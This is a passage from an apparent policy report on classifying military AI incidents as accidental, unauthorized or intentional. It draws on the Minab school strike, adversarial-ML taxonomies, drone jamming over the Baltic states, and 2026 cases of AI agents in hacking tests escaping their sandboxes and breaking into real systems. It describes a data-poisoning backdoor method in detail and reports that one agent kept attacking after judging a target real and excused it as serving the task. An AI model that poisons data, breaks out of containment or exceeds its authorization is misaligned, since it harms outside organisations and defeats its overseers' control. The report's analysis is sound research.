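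Fewer details about the warnings are public. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites CNN as reporting that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in promoting this version, but it agrees with O'Connor's summary of American press coverage.

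### How far AI was involved

No source establishes that AI caused the error. The software in question, the Maven Smart System made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other data so that officers can plan strikes in one program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven also drew on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

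The first accounts blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. Human reviewers normally recheck such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but without older images for comparison they would have had little reason to doubt the record. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer, also quotes officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

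Later reports described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target because military records still labeled it a Guard Corps facility. They said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that target-list work that once took hours had taken minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

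These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in the records for years, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people accepted the recommendation. The strike might have happened without Maven, since planners could have taken the same compound from the old list, but a slower process would have given somebody more time to look at a recent photograph.

CCTV reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, while a Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Maven worked as intended if its function was only to turn records into target recommendations, but it failed if it was also supposed to catch outdated records. Investigators cannot say whether an AI-enabled system malfunctioned until somebody has specified what it was supposed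 to do, and here the maker and some of the users seem to have had different functions in mind.

Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, and officials who would rather blame software than their own staff have an interest in it too. The unpublished findings are the best chance of checking what any of them say.

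David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, also believes that a person made the final decision, though EconoTimes notes that this was only his assessment. Even if he is right, a person who approves a recommendation in moments may add little judgment of their own. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence on a target.

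### Three objects of intent

The report carried by KEYT calls Minab an "accidental strike". According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the UN mission found that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building. If the officials' account is correct, both descriptions are true, because the attackers meant to hit that building but did not know it was a school.

The contradiction disappears once we specify what was intended. Someone can intend an act, such as firing a missile. They can also intend its effect, such as destroying whatever the missile is aimed at. And they can intend that effect on a particular object, knowing what the object is. The table applies these three kinds of intention to the cases so far, relying on Scharre for the F/A-18 and on officials' accounts for Minab and the Indian missile.

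| Event | Did anyone mean to fire? | Did they mean to destroy the target? | Did they mean to hit what the target really was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **British Tornado, 2003** | Yes | Yes | No, they meant to hit a missile |
| **American F/A-18, 2003** | Not at that moment | Yes, if it proved to be a missile | No |
| **School in Minab, 2026** | Yes | Yes | No, they meant to hit a military facility |
| **Indian missile in Pakistan, 2022** | No | No | No |
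| **A strike on a known school (invented)** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer is the same in every column only for the Indian missile and the invented strike, so a single word is enough for each. For the Tornado and Minab, "intentional" correctly describes the firing and "accidental" the victim, so each government can honestly defend whichever word suits it. The F/A-18 is less clear because, on Scharre's account, nobody chose to fire at that moment, and "intentional" fits only the preparations for a shot.

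Melanie Sisson's phrase "intentional destruction of function" is hard to apply to the Minab strike. If the records were as officials describe, the planners meant to end the Guard Corps' use of the site. The Guard Corps had already stopped using it, and the strike instead ended the site's use as a school. The missiles hit the intended building but destroyed a different function from the one the planners had in mind. An official who entered the intended function on a form would report a success or a harmless miss, so the form should record the function that was actually lost.

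It should also cover deaths. Sisson lists civilian deaths among the effects of a crisis, but the four categories refer only to function. It would be grotesque to describe the deaths of more than 150 people as the destruction of a school's function. The same applies to the deaths of the pilots in 2003.

The Tornado shootdown also fits badly into Sisson's division between technical failures and government uses. The software wrongly labeled a friendly aircraft as a missile, but it did so by correctly applying its designers' criteria, and a crew then decided to fire. The fault was in the criteria and in the instruction to trust them. An agreed text would have to specify whether "error" includes software that correctly follows a bad rule.

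### "Unintended engagement" in American policy

The Pentagon calls hitting the wrong target an "unintended engagement". Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to one. The January 2023 version defines the term as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets" of American military operations. The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

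The definition concerns the target, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the launch was deliberate. A crew can fire on purpose and still produce an unintended engagement. The definition also covers foreseen side effects if they are worse than the law or the commander would accept. The Tornado shootdown clearly fits, since nobody meant to target a British aircraft.

Minab is harder to classify, because the definition does not specify how to describe the target. Commanders intended to hit "the building at these coordinates" but not "a primary school", so whether the engagement was intended depends on which description is used. The second must be the sensible one, because under the first almost no misidentification would count as unintended. The Patriot crew, for example, intended to hit the track on their screen. A text for two rival governments should state this explicitly, for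 example by defining an unintended engagement as force against an object that those who approved the attack believed to be something else.

The words "commanders or operators" leave another gap when the two disagree. If an officer fires at a foreign ship against orders, the engagement could be read as unintended, because the commander did not want it, or as intended, because the officer, as the operator, did. Sisson's label "accidental/unauthorized" would at least cover this case.

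The directive also applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven recommends targets to people, so it appears to fall outside the directive. At Minab, the reported errors happened in a database, a recommendation and a review, before anyone launched a missile. A definition for military AI in general would have to cover mistakes that begin in such software, even if the missile flies exactly where its operators send it.

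### Does "accident" excuse carelessness?

Many people would object to calling Minab an accident, because the word suggests bad luck. Governments have used similar words before. In *Mistakes in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) recall an American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon later called it a "tragic mistake". Hathaway and Khan point out that people usually treat such events as sad but inevitable.

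The objection is strongest when a commander benefits from not knowing what a target is. A commander who never checks whether a building is a school cannot intend to hit a school, so a test based only on intent counts more strikes as accidents when an army checks less. The problem grows with the number of targets, and O'Connor reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war. If one percent of the entries on such a list were out of date, to use an invented figure, the army should expect about ten wrong targets in a day. For any known error rate, planners could predict roughly how many mistakes there would be, even though nobody would intend any particular one.

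Lawyers deal with this by grading carelessness. Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Recklessness is more serious, and means knowingly taking a substantial risk without good reason. The reported facts about Minab could support either, and the most important fact still missing from the public record is who received which warnings. If the only warning was the analyst's 2019 note, in a system the planners did not see, then the planners did not know of the risk, and the failure looks like negligence by the institutions that kept the two systems apart. If commanders saw a warning that the intelligence was out of date and bypassed it, recklessness is the better word.

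The UN mission has already called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States acted "wilfully", which it explained as recklessness. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission reached its finding without the Pentagon's report.

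Legal scholars disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, thinks the strike breached the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects, but that the war crime of attacking them requires intention and knowledge. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that an attack resulting from recklessness may still be criminal. The dispute is older than military AI. After American forces hit a hospital in Afghanistan, *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016) examined whether "intentionally directing attacks" covers recklessness, and called the issue "exceedingly complex".

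This is a reason to avoid the word "wilful" in an agreed definition. Some lawyers apply it to recklessness and others only to full intent, so two governments could sign the same sentence and mean different things. The dispute also concerns only the most serious kind of liability. Boothby notes that even after a genuine mistake, attackers still have a duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) argues that individuals could more realistically be punished under American military law, because it can penalize culpable neglect of duty without proof that anybody meant to hit a school.

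Still, replacing "accidental" with "intentional" would create a different danger. Suppose a warship from country A mistakes a patrol aircraft from country B for a missile and shoots it down. B's leaders urgently need to know whether A has decided to attack B's forces. If A's crew was badly trained, B has every reason to demand compensation and punishment, but no reason to expect a second attack. A label that put this event together with a planned ambush would hide what matters most for preventing a war. (B also has to decide whether to believe A, as Pakistan did with India.)

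It is better to record intent and care separately. One entry would state whether those who approved the attack knew what the target was, and another would place their care on a scale from reasonable care through negligence to recklessness. In the Tornado case, they plainly did not know, and the ruling on care depends on whose care is being judged. The Patriot crew followed their training, and the more serious questions concern whoever set the missile criteria and sent a battery to war without its communications equipment. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the whole targeting process, including any stage that uses AI to support decisions.

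The two entries would need different deadlines. A government can often say within a day that it mistook a target, but judging how careful its forces were takes an inquiry. Without a deadline for the second entry, a government could claim a mistake at once and never account for any carelessness behind it. Publication would also help outsiders check decisions. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

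## Attack or fault: corrupted data, jammed signals and AI agents

Officials traced the Minab strike to an outdated record that people had failed to correct. An AI model's error can be harder to trace, because enemy interference and an ordinary fault may cause the same wrong output. A government that cannot explain why its own system failed cannot honestly report an accident and has no sound basis for accusing a rival.

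### A drone that misreads a ship

In an invented example, a patrol drone from country A photographs an unarmed survey ship from country B. The AI model on board compares the photograph with nearby radar tracks, labels the ship a missile boat with 94 percent confidence, and sends the label to A's fleet. One of A's frigates points its fire-control radar at the survey ship, as a warship does before it shoots, and B demands an explanation.

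A's engineers consider four causes. Low winter sun and ice on the deck may have changed the ship's outline, and nearly all the training photographs were taken in summer. Somebody may have mislabeled photographs in the training data. B's crew may have fitted painted panels that make the model classify the ship as a missile boat. Or a jammer may have blocked satellite navigation, so the drone miscalculated its position and matched its photograph to the radar track of a real missile boat several kilometers away.

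The frigate's log would look the same in each case. The confidence score doesn't help to tell the cases apart, because it reflects how well the evidence fits the patterns the model has learned, and the score can be very high even when a pattern is wrong.

If the drone kept the photograph, the engineers can run it through the model again with the correct position. If the model now gets the answer right, they should suspect the navigation signal. The drone's receiver may have recorded a burst of noise on the satellite frequencies, and other aircraft nearby may have lost the signal too.

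If the model repeats the mistake, the engineers can try an older version. If only the newer version fails, the cause may be data added since, although an update can also make a model worse without tampering. If the panels come off, A could photograph the ship again to test for deception. Unfamiliar conditions are the hardest cause to confirm. The engineers can check whether the model also misreads other ships in winter light, but a real weakness in winter doesn't rule out tampering.

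Even a firm answer about the mechanism would leave the question of intent open, because each cause has an innocent and a hostile version.

| Cause | Innocent version | Hostile version | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar conditions** | Nobody tested the model in winter | B sails in weather that it knows the model handles badly | A's test results by season and ship type |
| **Corrupted training data** | A careless contractor mislabels photographs | Somebody working for B mislabels them on purpose | The complete training data, with the origin of each photograph and label |
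| **Deceptive input** | A new paint scheme happens to confuse the model | B designs the panels to confuse it | Dated photographs of the ship and B's orders for the paint |
| **Jammed signal** | B is protecting a port from someone else's drones | B is jamming A's drone | Signal records from several receivers and the jammer's log |

A holds most of the records about the mechanism, and B holds several of the records about intent. Some records may not exist. For example, a small drone might send only the label to save bandwidth, then crash into the sea with the photograph. A decision that A's engineers made years earlier about data storage may therefore determine whether anyone can classify the event.

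The hostile versions also reverse the roles of A and B. A's frigate made the threatening move, but if B planted the wrong labels, B had already disrupted the drone's function by falsifying it. As with the jammed drone in the earlier example, Melanie Sisson's categories would not cover what B did.

### What the taxonomies leave out

Computer scientists have classified such failures for years. The current US reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

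For models that make predictions, such as the drone's, attackers can have three goals. An availability attack disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to a service. An integrity attack makes the model perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants. A privacy attack extracts restricted information, such as the training data or the model's internal settings. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means trying to get around developers' restrictions on a model.

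Poisoning takes place during training, when an attacker changes the data or the model itself. Evasion takes place after training and changes the input to the finished model, as the painted panels do.

All of these attacks are deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and they leave attacks on the computers that run a model to older cybersecurity taxonomies. A's engineers could use the NIST list to describe an attack once they had established that one had occurred, but it would not help them decide whether bad labels came from a spy or a tired contractor.

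An older list, published by Microsoft in 2019, covers both attacks and faults. It describes 17 ways in which machine learning can fail, 11 of them "intentional" and six "unintentional". An intentional failure is the work of an adversary trying to subvert the system. An unintentional failure is an unsafe result produced without an adversary, for example because conditions differ from those in training or because nobody tested the system realistically. The list is now mainly of historical interest. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) calls it one of the earliest industry efforts of its kind and introduces a newer taxonomy for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision.

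Microsoft and Sisson use "intentional" in different senses, which is a problem for anyone drafting an agreement. In Microsoft's 2019 list, a failure is intentional if somebody meant to make an AI system fail, while in Sisson's categories, a disruption is intentional if a government meant to cause it with an AI system. If A's drone jams a frigate on orders and works perfectly, that is an intentional disruption under Sisson's categories but not a failure under Microsoft's list. If B's panels fool the drone, the failure is intentional in Microsoft's sense but not in Sisson's. American and Chinese engineers who had learned the word from Microsoft could misread a text that diplomats had drafted with Sisson's categories in mind.

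Sisson's four forms of disruption match the two lists only roughly.

| Sisson's form | Closest attack in the NIST taxonomy | Closest entries in Microsoft's 2019 list |
|---|---|---|
| **Corruption** (altered data) | Data poisoning, which can harm integrity or availability | Intentional: poisoning |
| **Distortion** (altered signal) | Evasion, an integrity attack | Intentional: altered inputs, including physical objects. Unintentional: noisy or tilted images |
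| **Denial** (users shut out) | Availability attacks in general | No separate entry |
| **Flooding** (too much traffic) | Energy-latency attacks, which make a model slow and costly to run | No separate entry |

The navigation jammer falls outside the NIST taxonomy because it attacks a radio signal and would work equally well against a drone with no AI. Sisson's forms do not include privacy attacks. If a spy copies the drone's model, the drone loses no function, although B could use the copy to design better panels. Governments would probably treat the theft as espionage, and a definition based on loss of function can reasonably leave it out.

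### Poisoned data that looks harmless

Of the four causes, corrupted training data may be the hardest to find. Inspecting each batch of data before using it can miss the corruption, and so can training a small test model on the batch to see how it behaves, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed in November.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model, which means they gave an already trained model more training. The poisoned data consisted of 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model had produced when told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German.

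The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, produced without the German instruction or the name Michael. The resulting model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never answered the comparison prompts in German. It had acquired a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

Adding clean data strengthened the poison, though people usually expect it to do the opposite. The researchers ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that the larger mixture just gave the model more training. A model trained for equally long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 percent. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned, and vanished when all or none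 were.

An experiment with images is more similar to the patrol drone example. Clarke and colleagues trained a simple program to read handwritten digits, and some of its training pictures had a white patch and the same wrong label. With 500 such pictures, the program gave that label to 9.8 percent of test digits that had the patch but belonged to other classes. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled training pictures without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5 percent. The program almost never gave that wrong label to test digits without the patch.

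The proposed explanation is that the program needs to compare pictures of the same digits with and without the patch. If every picture of certain digits has the patch, the program cannot learn whether the wrong label goes with the patch or with the digit. If some pictures of those digits are clean, the program links the wrong label to the patch.

Suppose A buys ship photographs from two suppliers and tests each batch separately. One batch contains wrong labels but has little effect in its test, and the other is sound. A model trained on both could misread B's ships in a way that neither test predicted. To find the cause, A's investigators would need the complete training set and enough computing power to retrain the model without each batch in turn. Separate certificates for the two batches would be little use. The investigators would also have to explain why sound data from an honest supplier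 helped cause the failure.

The results come from small models and poison that the researchers prepared themselves. The effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples and was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. One model, given 100,000 poisoned lists, learned to answer in German without any clean data. The study is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a military system, but it weakens the assurances a government could give, because A could tell B that it had found no poison without being able to rule it out. Vassilev and colleagues observe that most defenses against attacks on machine learning are used because they seem to work in practice, and that nobody has proved the common algorithms secure.

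A dishonest government could take advantage of the same uncertainty. If A had deliberately threatened the survey ship, it could say that an unknown party had corrupted its data, and B would have no way to check.

### Ukrainian drones in Latvia

Jamming usually leaves better evidence than poisoned data does, because many receivers can pick up the same signal. But a well-documented case from 2026 shows that much can remain in dispute even after everyone agrees whose drones were involved. The published reports do not mention AI aboard the drones, so the case bears only on how to classify the effects of jamming.

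On 7 May 2026 two drones flew from Russian airspace into Latvia, a NATO member, and hit a fuel depot near Rēzekne, 40 kilometers from the border. They damaged four empty storage tanks and injured nobody, according to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026). Three days later Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian. He blamed Russian electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to block or deceive an enemy's equipment, for "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia".

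Höller regards Sybiha's statement as the strongest public confirmation so far that Moscow deliberately redirects drones, but the words he quotes support only the claim that Russia turned the drones away from their targets, not that it sent them into Latvia on purpose. Turning drones away is ordinary air defense for a country under attack. Deliberately sending them into Latvia would be far more serious, since it would amount to using a Ukrainian weapon against a NATO country. Ukraine also has a strong motive to blame Russia for damage that Ukrainian drones did to a friendly country.

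The technique would be a clue to intent. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the drone may drift, and the jammer's operator has little control over where it ends up. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the drone miscalculates its position and the operator may be able to steer it to some extent. In Sisson's terms, jamming is denial and spoofing is distortion. Evidence of spoofing would make a deliberate strike on Latvia more plausible but would not prove it, because an operator may spoof a drone just to get it away from a refinery.

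Russia gave a different account of Ukrainian drones in the region. *Baltic States Provide Airspace for Ukrainian Drones Attacking Russian Infrastructure* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Mikhail Galuzin as saying that the Baltic countries had been enabling Ukrainian attacks. Two days later, in Sputnik's *NATO Shield Won't Save Latvia From Russian Retaliation* (2026), Galuzin warned that Latvia would face consequences if it took part in strikes on Russia. The next day, Latvia summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires and handed over a protest note. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs lodges a protest* (2026), from Latvia's foreign ministry, describes the note as rejecting "Russia's lies".

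A drone over Latvia could be a Ukrainian accident, the result of a Russian diversion or, according to Moscow, part of an attack that Latvia had allowed. Moscow's version is the most dangerous because it would give Russia a pretext to retaliate against Latvia, even though, as far as the public evidence shows, Latvia's only involvement in the strike at Rēzekne was being hit.

Different countries hold some of the useful evidence: Latvia has the wreckage, Ukraine knows the planned route, and Russia knows what its transmitters were doing. Ukraine took a small step toward pooling evidence after a similar crash in Lithuania on 18 October, in which a drone damaged a moving car. In Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026), the foreign ministry says only that Russian electronic warfare "may" have been the cause, and offers to share information with Lithuania to establish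 what happened. As in the Bayes example about missiles, this offer should count for more than Sybiha's unqualified assertion in May.

Lithuania had also experienced the reverse on the night of 15 September, when NATO jets shot down an armed Russian drone over the country. Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) reports that President Gitanas Nausėda cited preliminary information that the drone had been heading for Ukraine when Ukrainian electronic warfare threw it off course. In Meduza's account, Nausėda treated this as a misfortune that might happen again and did not suggest that Ukraine had aimed the drone at Lithuania. If the reports are right, Russia and Ukraine did much the same thing, but only Russia was accused of intent. Lithuania has sound political reasons to trust Ukraine more, but an agreed definition would have to classify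 both acts the same way.

It could do so by separating each act from its effects, as with the German wind turbines. At Rēzekne, Ukraine intentionally launched the drones and accidentally damaged the depot. If Sybiha is right, Russia intentionally disrupted the drones' navigation, but it is unknown whether Russia intended the damage in Latvia. The entry for lost function would look almost trivial because the tanks were empty, even though the strike led to the resignation of Latvia's defense minister.

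The word "accidental" also becomes less convincing as incidents recur. Ukrainian drones had already crashed in the Baltic states in March, so by May both Ukraine and Russia could foresee that a diverted drone might land there. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported that at least four more strayed into Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November, during Ukrainian strikes on Russia. Both governments had accepted the risk of more incursions, even if neither wanted any of them.

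### Agents outside their test environments

In the Baltic cases, people launched every drone and operated every jammer. In 2026, however, two AI companies reported that AI agents had broken into real computer systems without any of their staff ordering it. The intrusions happened during civilian tests of how well the agents could hack, but they are the best public evidence of how an unordered intrusion looks to the victim and to the agents' owner.

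In July, agents running on models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity, and started its own investigation, before the two companies connected it with OpenAI's test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, OpenAI concluded that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

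Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 20 July. During those four days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, and OpenAI did not know that the agent was its own. One team inside OpenAI had noticed some of the agents' earlier unapproved behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp the extent of that behavior. A government in that position could sincerely deny responsibility and have to admit it days later.

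The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own tests. It found six runs, amounting to three incidents, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest incidents dated from April and that the two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. If a reporting rule depended on victims coming forward, nobody would have reported either case.

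OpenAI called its models' actions "misaligned", meaning that they went against the goals of the tasks it had set, whereas Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic's reason was that people had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, and a misconfiguration had made this untrue. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and its own report complicates it: one model kept attacking after recognizing that the system was probably real, another considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and a third stopped. METR, an independent evaluation organization, investigated the OpenAI case with Redwood Research, and Anthropic was discussing a similar review with METR.

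Suppose that A's cyber command is testing an AI agent in a closed exercise, and the agent gets out and breaks into the network that handles supplies for B's navy. Deliveries stop for two days. B's analysts find stolen passwords and signs of a patient search for valuable files, although nobody in A's government wanted any of this to happen.

"Accidental" correctly describes A's intentions, but A's honest explanation would sound like a poor excuse to B because the intrusion was plainly purposeful. Analysts often treat skill and persistence as signs that somebody ordered an operation, and AI agents make those signs less reliable.

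"Unauthorized" conveys that the agent broke A's rules, but it also implies that the act was deliberate, and it is unclear whether software can intend anything. In reasoning that OpenAI published, an agent described an attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then argued that the goal was to find the solution. That text suggests an intention, but philosophers could debate for years whether it expresses one, and officials will have only hours to decide. The comparison with a disobedient officer also suggests the wrong remedy, since A cannot discipline software.

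The older taxonomies give some support to the label "technical failure". OpenAI found that a main cause was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and Microsoft's 2019 list classes reward hacking as an unintentional failure. However, the label suggests that a part broke, when people had decided to run both companies' tests without the usual safeguards and had not watched closely enough. Sisson's category of "malicious AI", a kind of unidentifiable error, fits no better, because Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and OpenAI was able to identify several causes.

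The best of the three is "accidental", provided that A also has to report what the agent was told to do and whether it broke through a barrier. The two companies' cases differ on the second point. Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open and attacked real targets that they mistook for part of an exercise. Their error resembles that of the Patriot crews of 2003, who meant to fire but were wrong about the target. OpenAI's models broke through the barrier. If A's agent had done the same, an assurance that A had "fixed the settings" would be much less comforting. Both cases would count as a loss of control under the Chinese glossary's definition, but under the American definition that would depend on whether A could still direct and oversee the agent.

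The number of cases is also a problem. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Two governments could not discuss that many one by one, so they would need a threshold for deciding which to discuss. As with the Indian missile, that threshold should count possible harm as well as actual harm.

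### New weaknesses or larger consequences?

Xiao Qian anticipated the problem that A would face in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, published in June 2026, a few weeks before the OpenAI incident. Xiao warns that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent", and is especially worried about cyber incidents, because China and the United States already distrust each other deeply and could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. In a crisis, Xiao argues, uncertainty about whether an incident was deliberate could itself be destabilizing.

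The companies' reports support the first half of the warning, that failures can look like attacks. They provide little evidence for the second half because they don't show how rivals would respond. Hugging Face and OpenAI cooperated within days, but they are American companies with no armies and strong reasons to work together. The drones at Rēzekne don't show how rivals would respond either, since Latvia, which did not treat them as a Ukrainian attack, is on friendly terms with Ukraine.

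Dominika Kunertova (2026) wrote *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* for the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington. Kunertova argues that military AI brings no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks, but that their consequences change once commanders depend on AI to see, decide and act. Kunertova also expects escalation to depend on physical damage and casualties rather than on whether a system uses AI.

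Much of this argument is persuasive. Long before AI, militaries jammed radios and painted ships to confuse the enemy, and spies tampered with supplies. The argument also suggests that a US-China definition shouldn't need a special category for AI when the effects are the same.

But familiar weaknesses can still create new problems of proof. An investigator who suspects sabotage in ordinary software can look for the lines of code that somebody changed. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment there was no such line, and the poisoned lists looked like any other numbers. AI agents add a further problem, because investigators can no longer assume that a person is behind a skilled, persistent intrusion. Kunertova concedes part of this point, arguing that complex AI-enabled systems can fail in ways that are difficult to distinguish from foreign interference, and that commanders with less time to decide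 will make more mistakes. Kunertova and Xiao are therefore closer than they first appear on how hard it is to tell an attack from a fault.

Kunertova's evidence comes from literature, interviews, scenarios and a closed workshop in Washington. Workshop participants ranked possible responses to an imagined AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region by how likely they were to escalate the conflict, and they preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare. The preference for electronic warfare is understandable, because jamming a drone seems milder than shooting at the people who launched it. But if Ukraine's account of the Rēzekne incident is right, electronic warfare sent two armed drones into Latvia, which was not fighting.

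Kunertova's recommendation that NATO "deter by ambiguity" would make false alarms more likely. NATO would keep its most sensitive AI systems opaque to adversaries while remaining accountable for them internally. An enemy that doesn't understand a system will find it harder to attack, but will also be less willing to believe that the system has failed. If A had kept everything about its patrol drone secret, B would have no way to check the explanation about winter light and ice on the deck, and would have to judge A by the frigate's radar.

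## Earlier arms control texts on accidents, interference and damage

Governments had trouble telling attacks from faults long before they used AI. The United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements in 1971 and 1989 that deal with accidents and interference. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty that defined force against satellites, and in 2014 they rewrote the definition. None of these texts mentions AI, so they are relevant here only for how they describe accidents, interference and damage. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, still looks to the Cold War for lessons about the channel for AI incidents that the American and Chinese governments agreed to form in September 2026.

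### A category for incidents that nobody can explain

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* in Washington on 30 September 1971. Most of its nine short articles cover what each government must tell the other and how quickly.

Under Article 1, each government maintains the safeguards it considers necessary against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. Under Article 2, the governments must notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or other "unexplained" incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also do everything it can to make the weapon harmless, or destroy it, before it causes damage.

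Melanie Sisson's joint label "accidental/unauthorized" therefore has a precedent more than fifty years old, but Sisson has no equivalent of "unexplained", which may be the most useful word in the article. A government can report an unexplained incident knowing only that something has happened. To call the incident accidental or unauthorized, it has to know whether anyone intended it.

In a hypothetical case, a nuclear missile leaves its silo in country A, and two minutes later A's leaders know that it is flying toward country B and that they did not order the launch. They don't know whether a circuit failed, a crew disobeyed or an intruder sent a false command, and finding out could take months. Under Article 2, they can still truthfully tell B at once what course the missile is on and that they are trying to destroy it.

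India took two days to explain its stray missile in 2022, and its later inquiry did not support the explanation. If India had been required to report incidents to Pakistan before it could explain them, it could have sent a report the same evening, and the inquiry would have completed that report instead of contradicting it. Because the flight was so short, even that report would probably have come too late to affect Pakistan's first decisions.

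Calling an event unexplained is no more convincing in itself than calling it an accident. A's message is more convincing if it includes information that B can check. If A gives the missile's course, B can compare it with its own radar data, and if A says it is trying to destroy the missile, B can watch for the attempt.

A government could go on calling an incident "unexplained" indefinitely, even after finding an embarrassing cause, because the agreement sets no deadline for an explanation. Article 5 allows either side to request information about other unexplained nuclear incidents, but does not expressly oblige the other side to answer.

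The threshold is also a problem because each government judges for itself whether an incident could create a risk of nuclear war. A government that doesn't report an incident can say it saw no such risk. Few leaders would want to report one, because they would be admitting in writing that their own weapon might have started a war.

### Reporting interference without accusing anyone

Article 3 of the 1971 agreement requires each government to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, provided that this could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty covers what a government detects, whereas governments usually report what their own forces have done.

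The word "signs" sets a low standard. If a third of the picture on A's warning radar goes blank, the cause could be a solar storm, a bad software update or a jammer in B. A can tell B what it sees without deciding on the cause, and so without accusing B. B can then switch off any powerful transmitter it has running in the area, or postpone a missile test it was about to carry out. If B blinded the radar on purpose, it learns that A has noticed.

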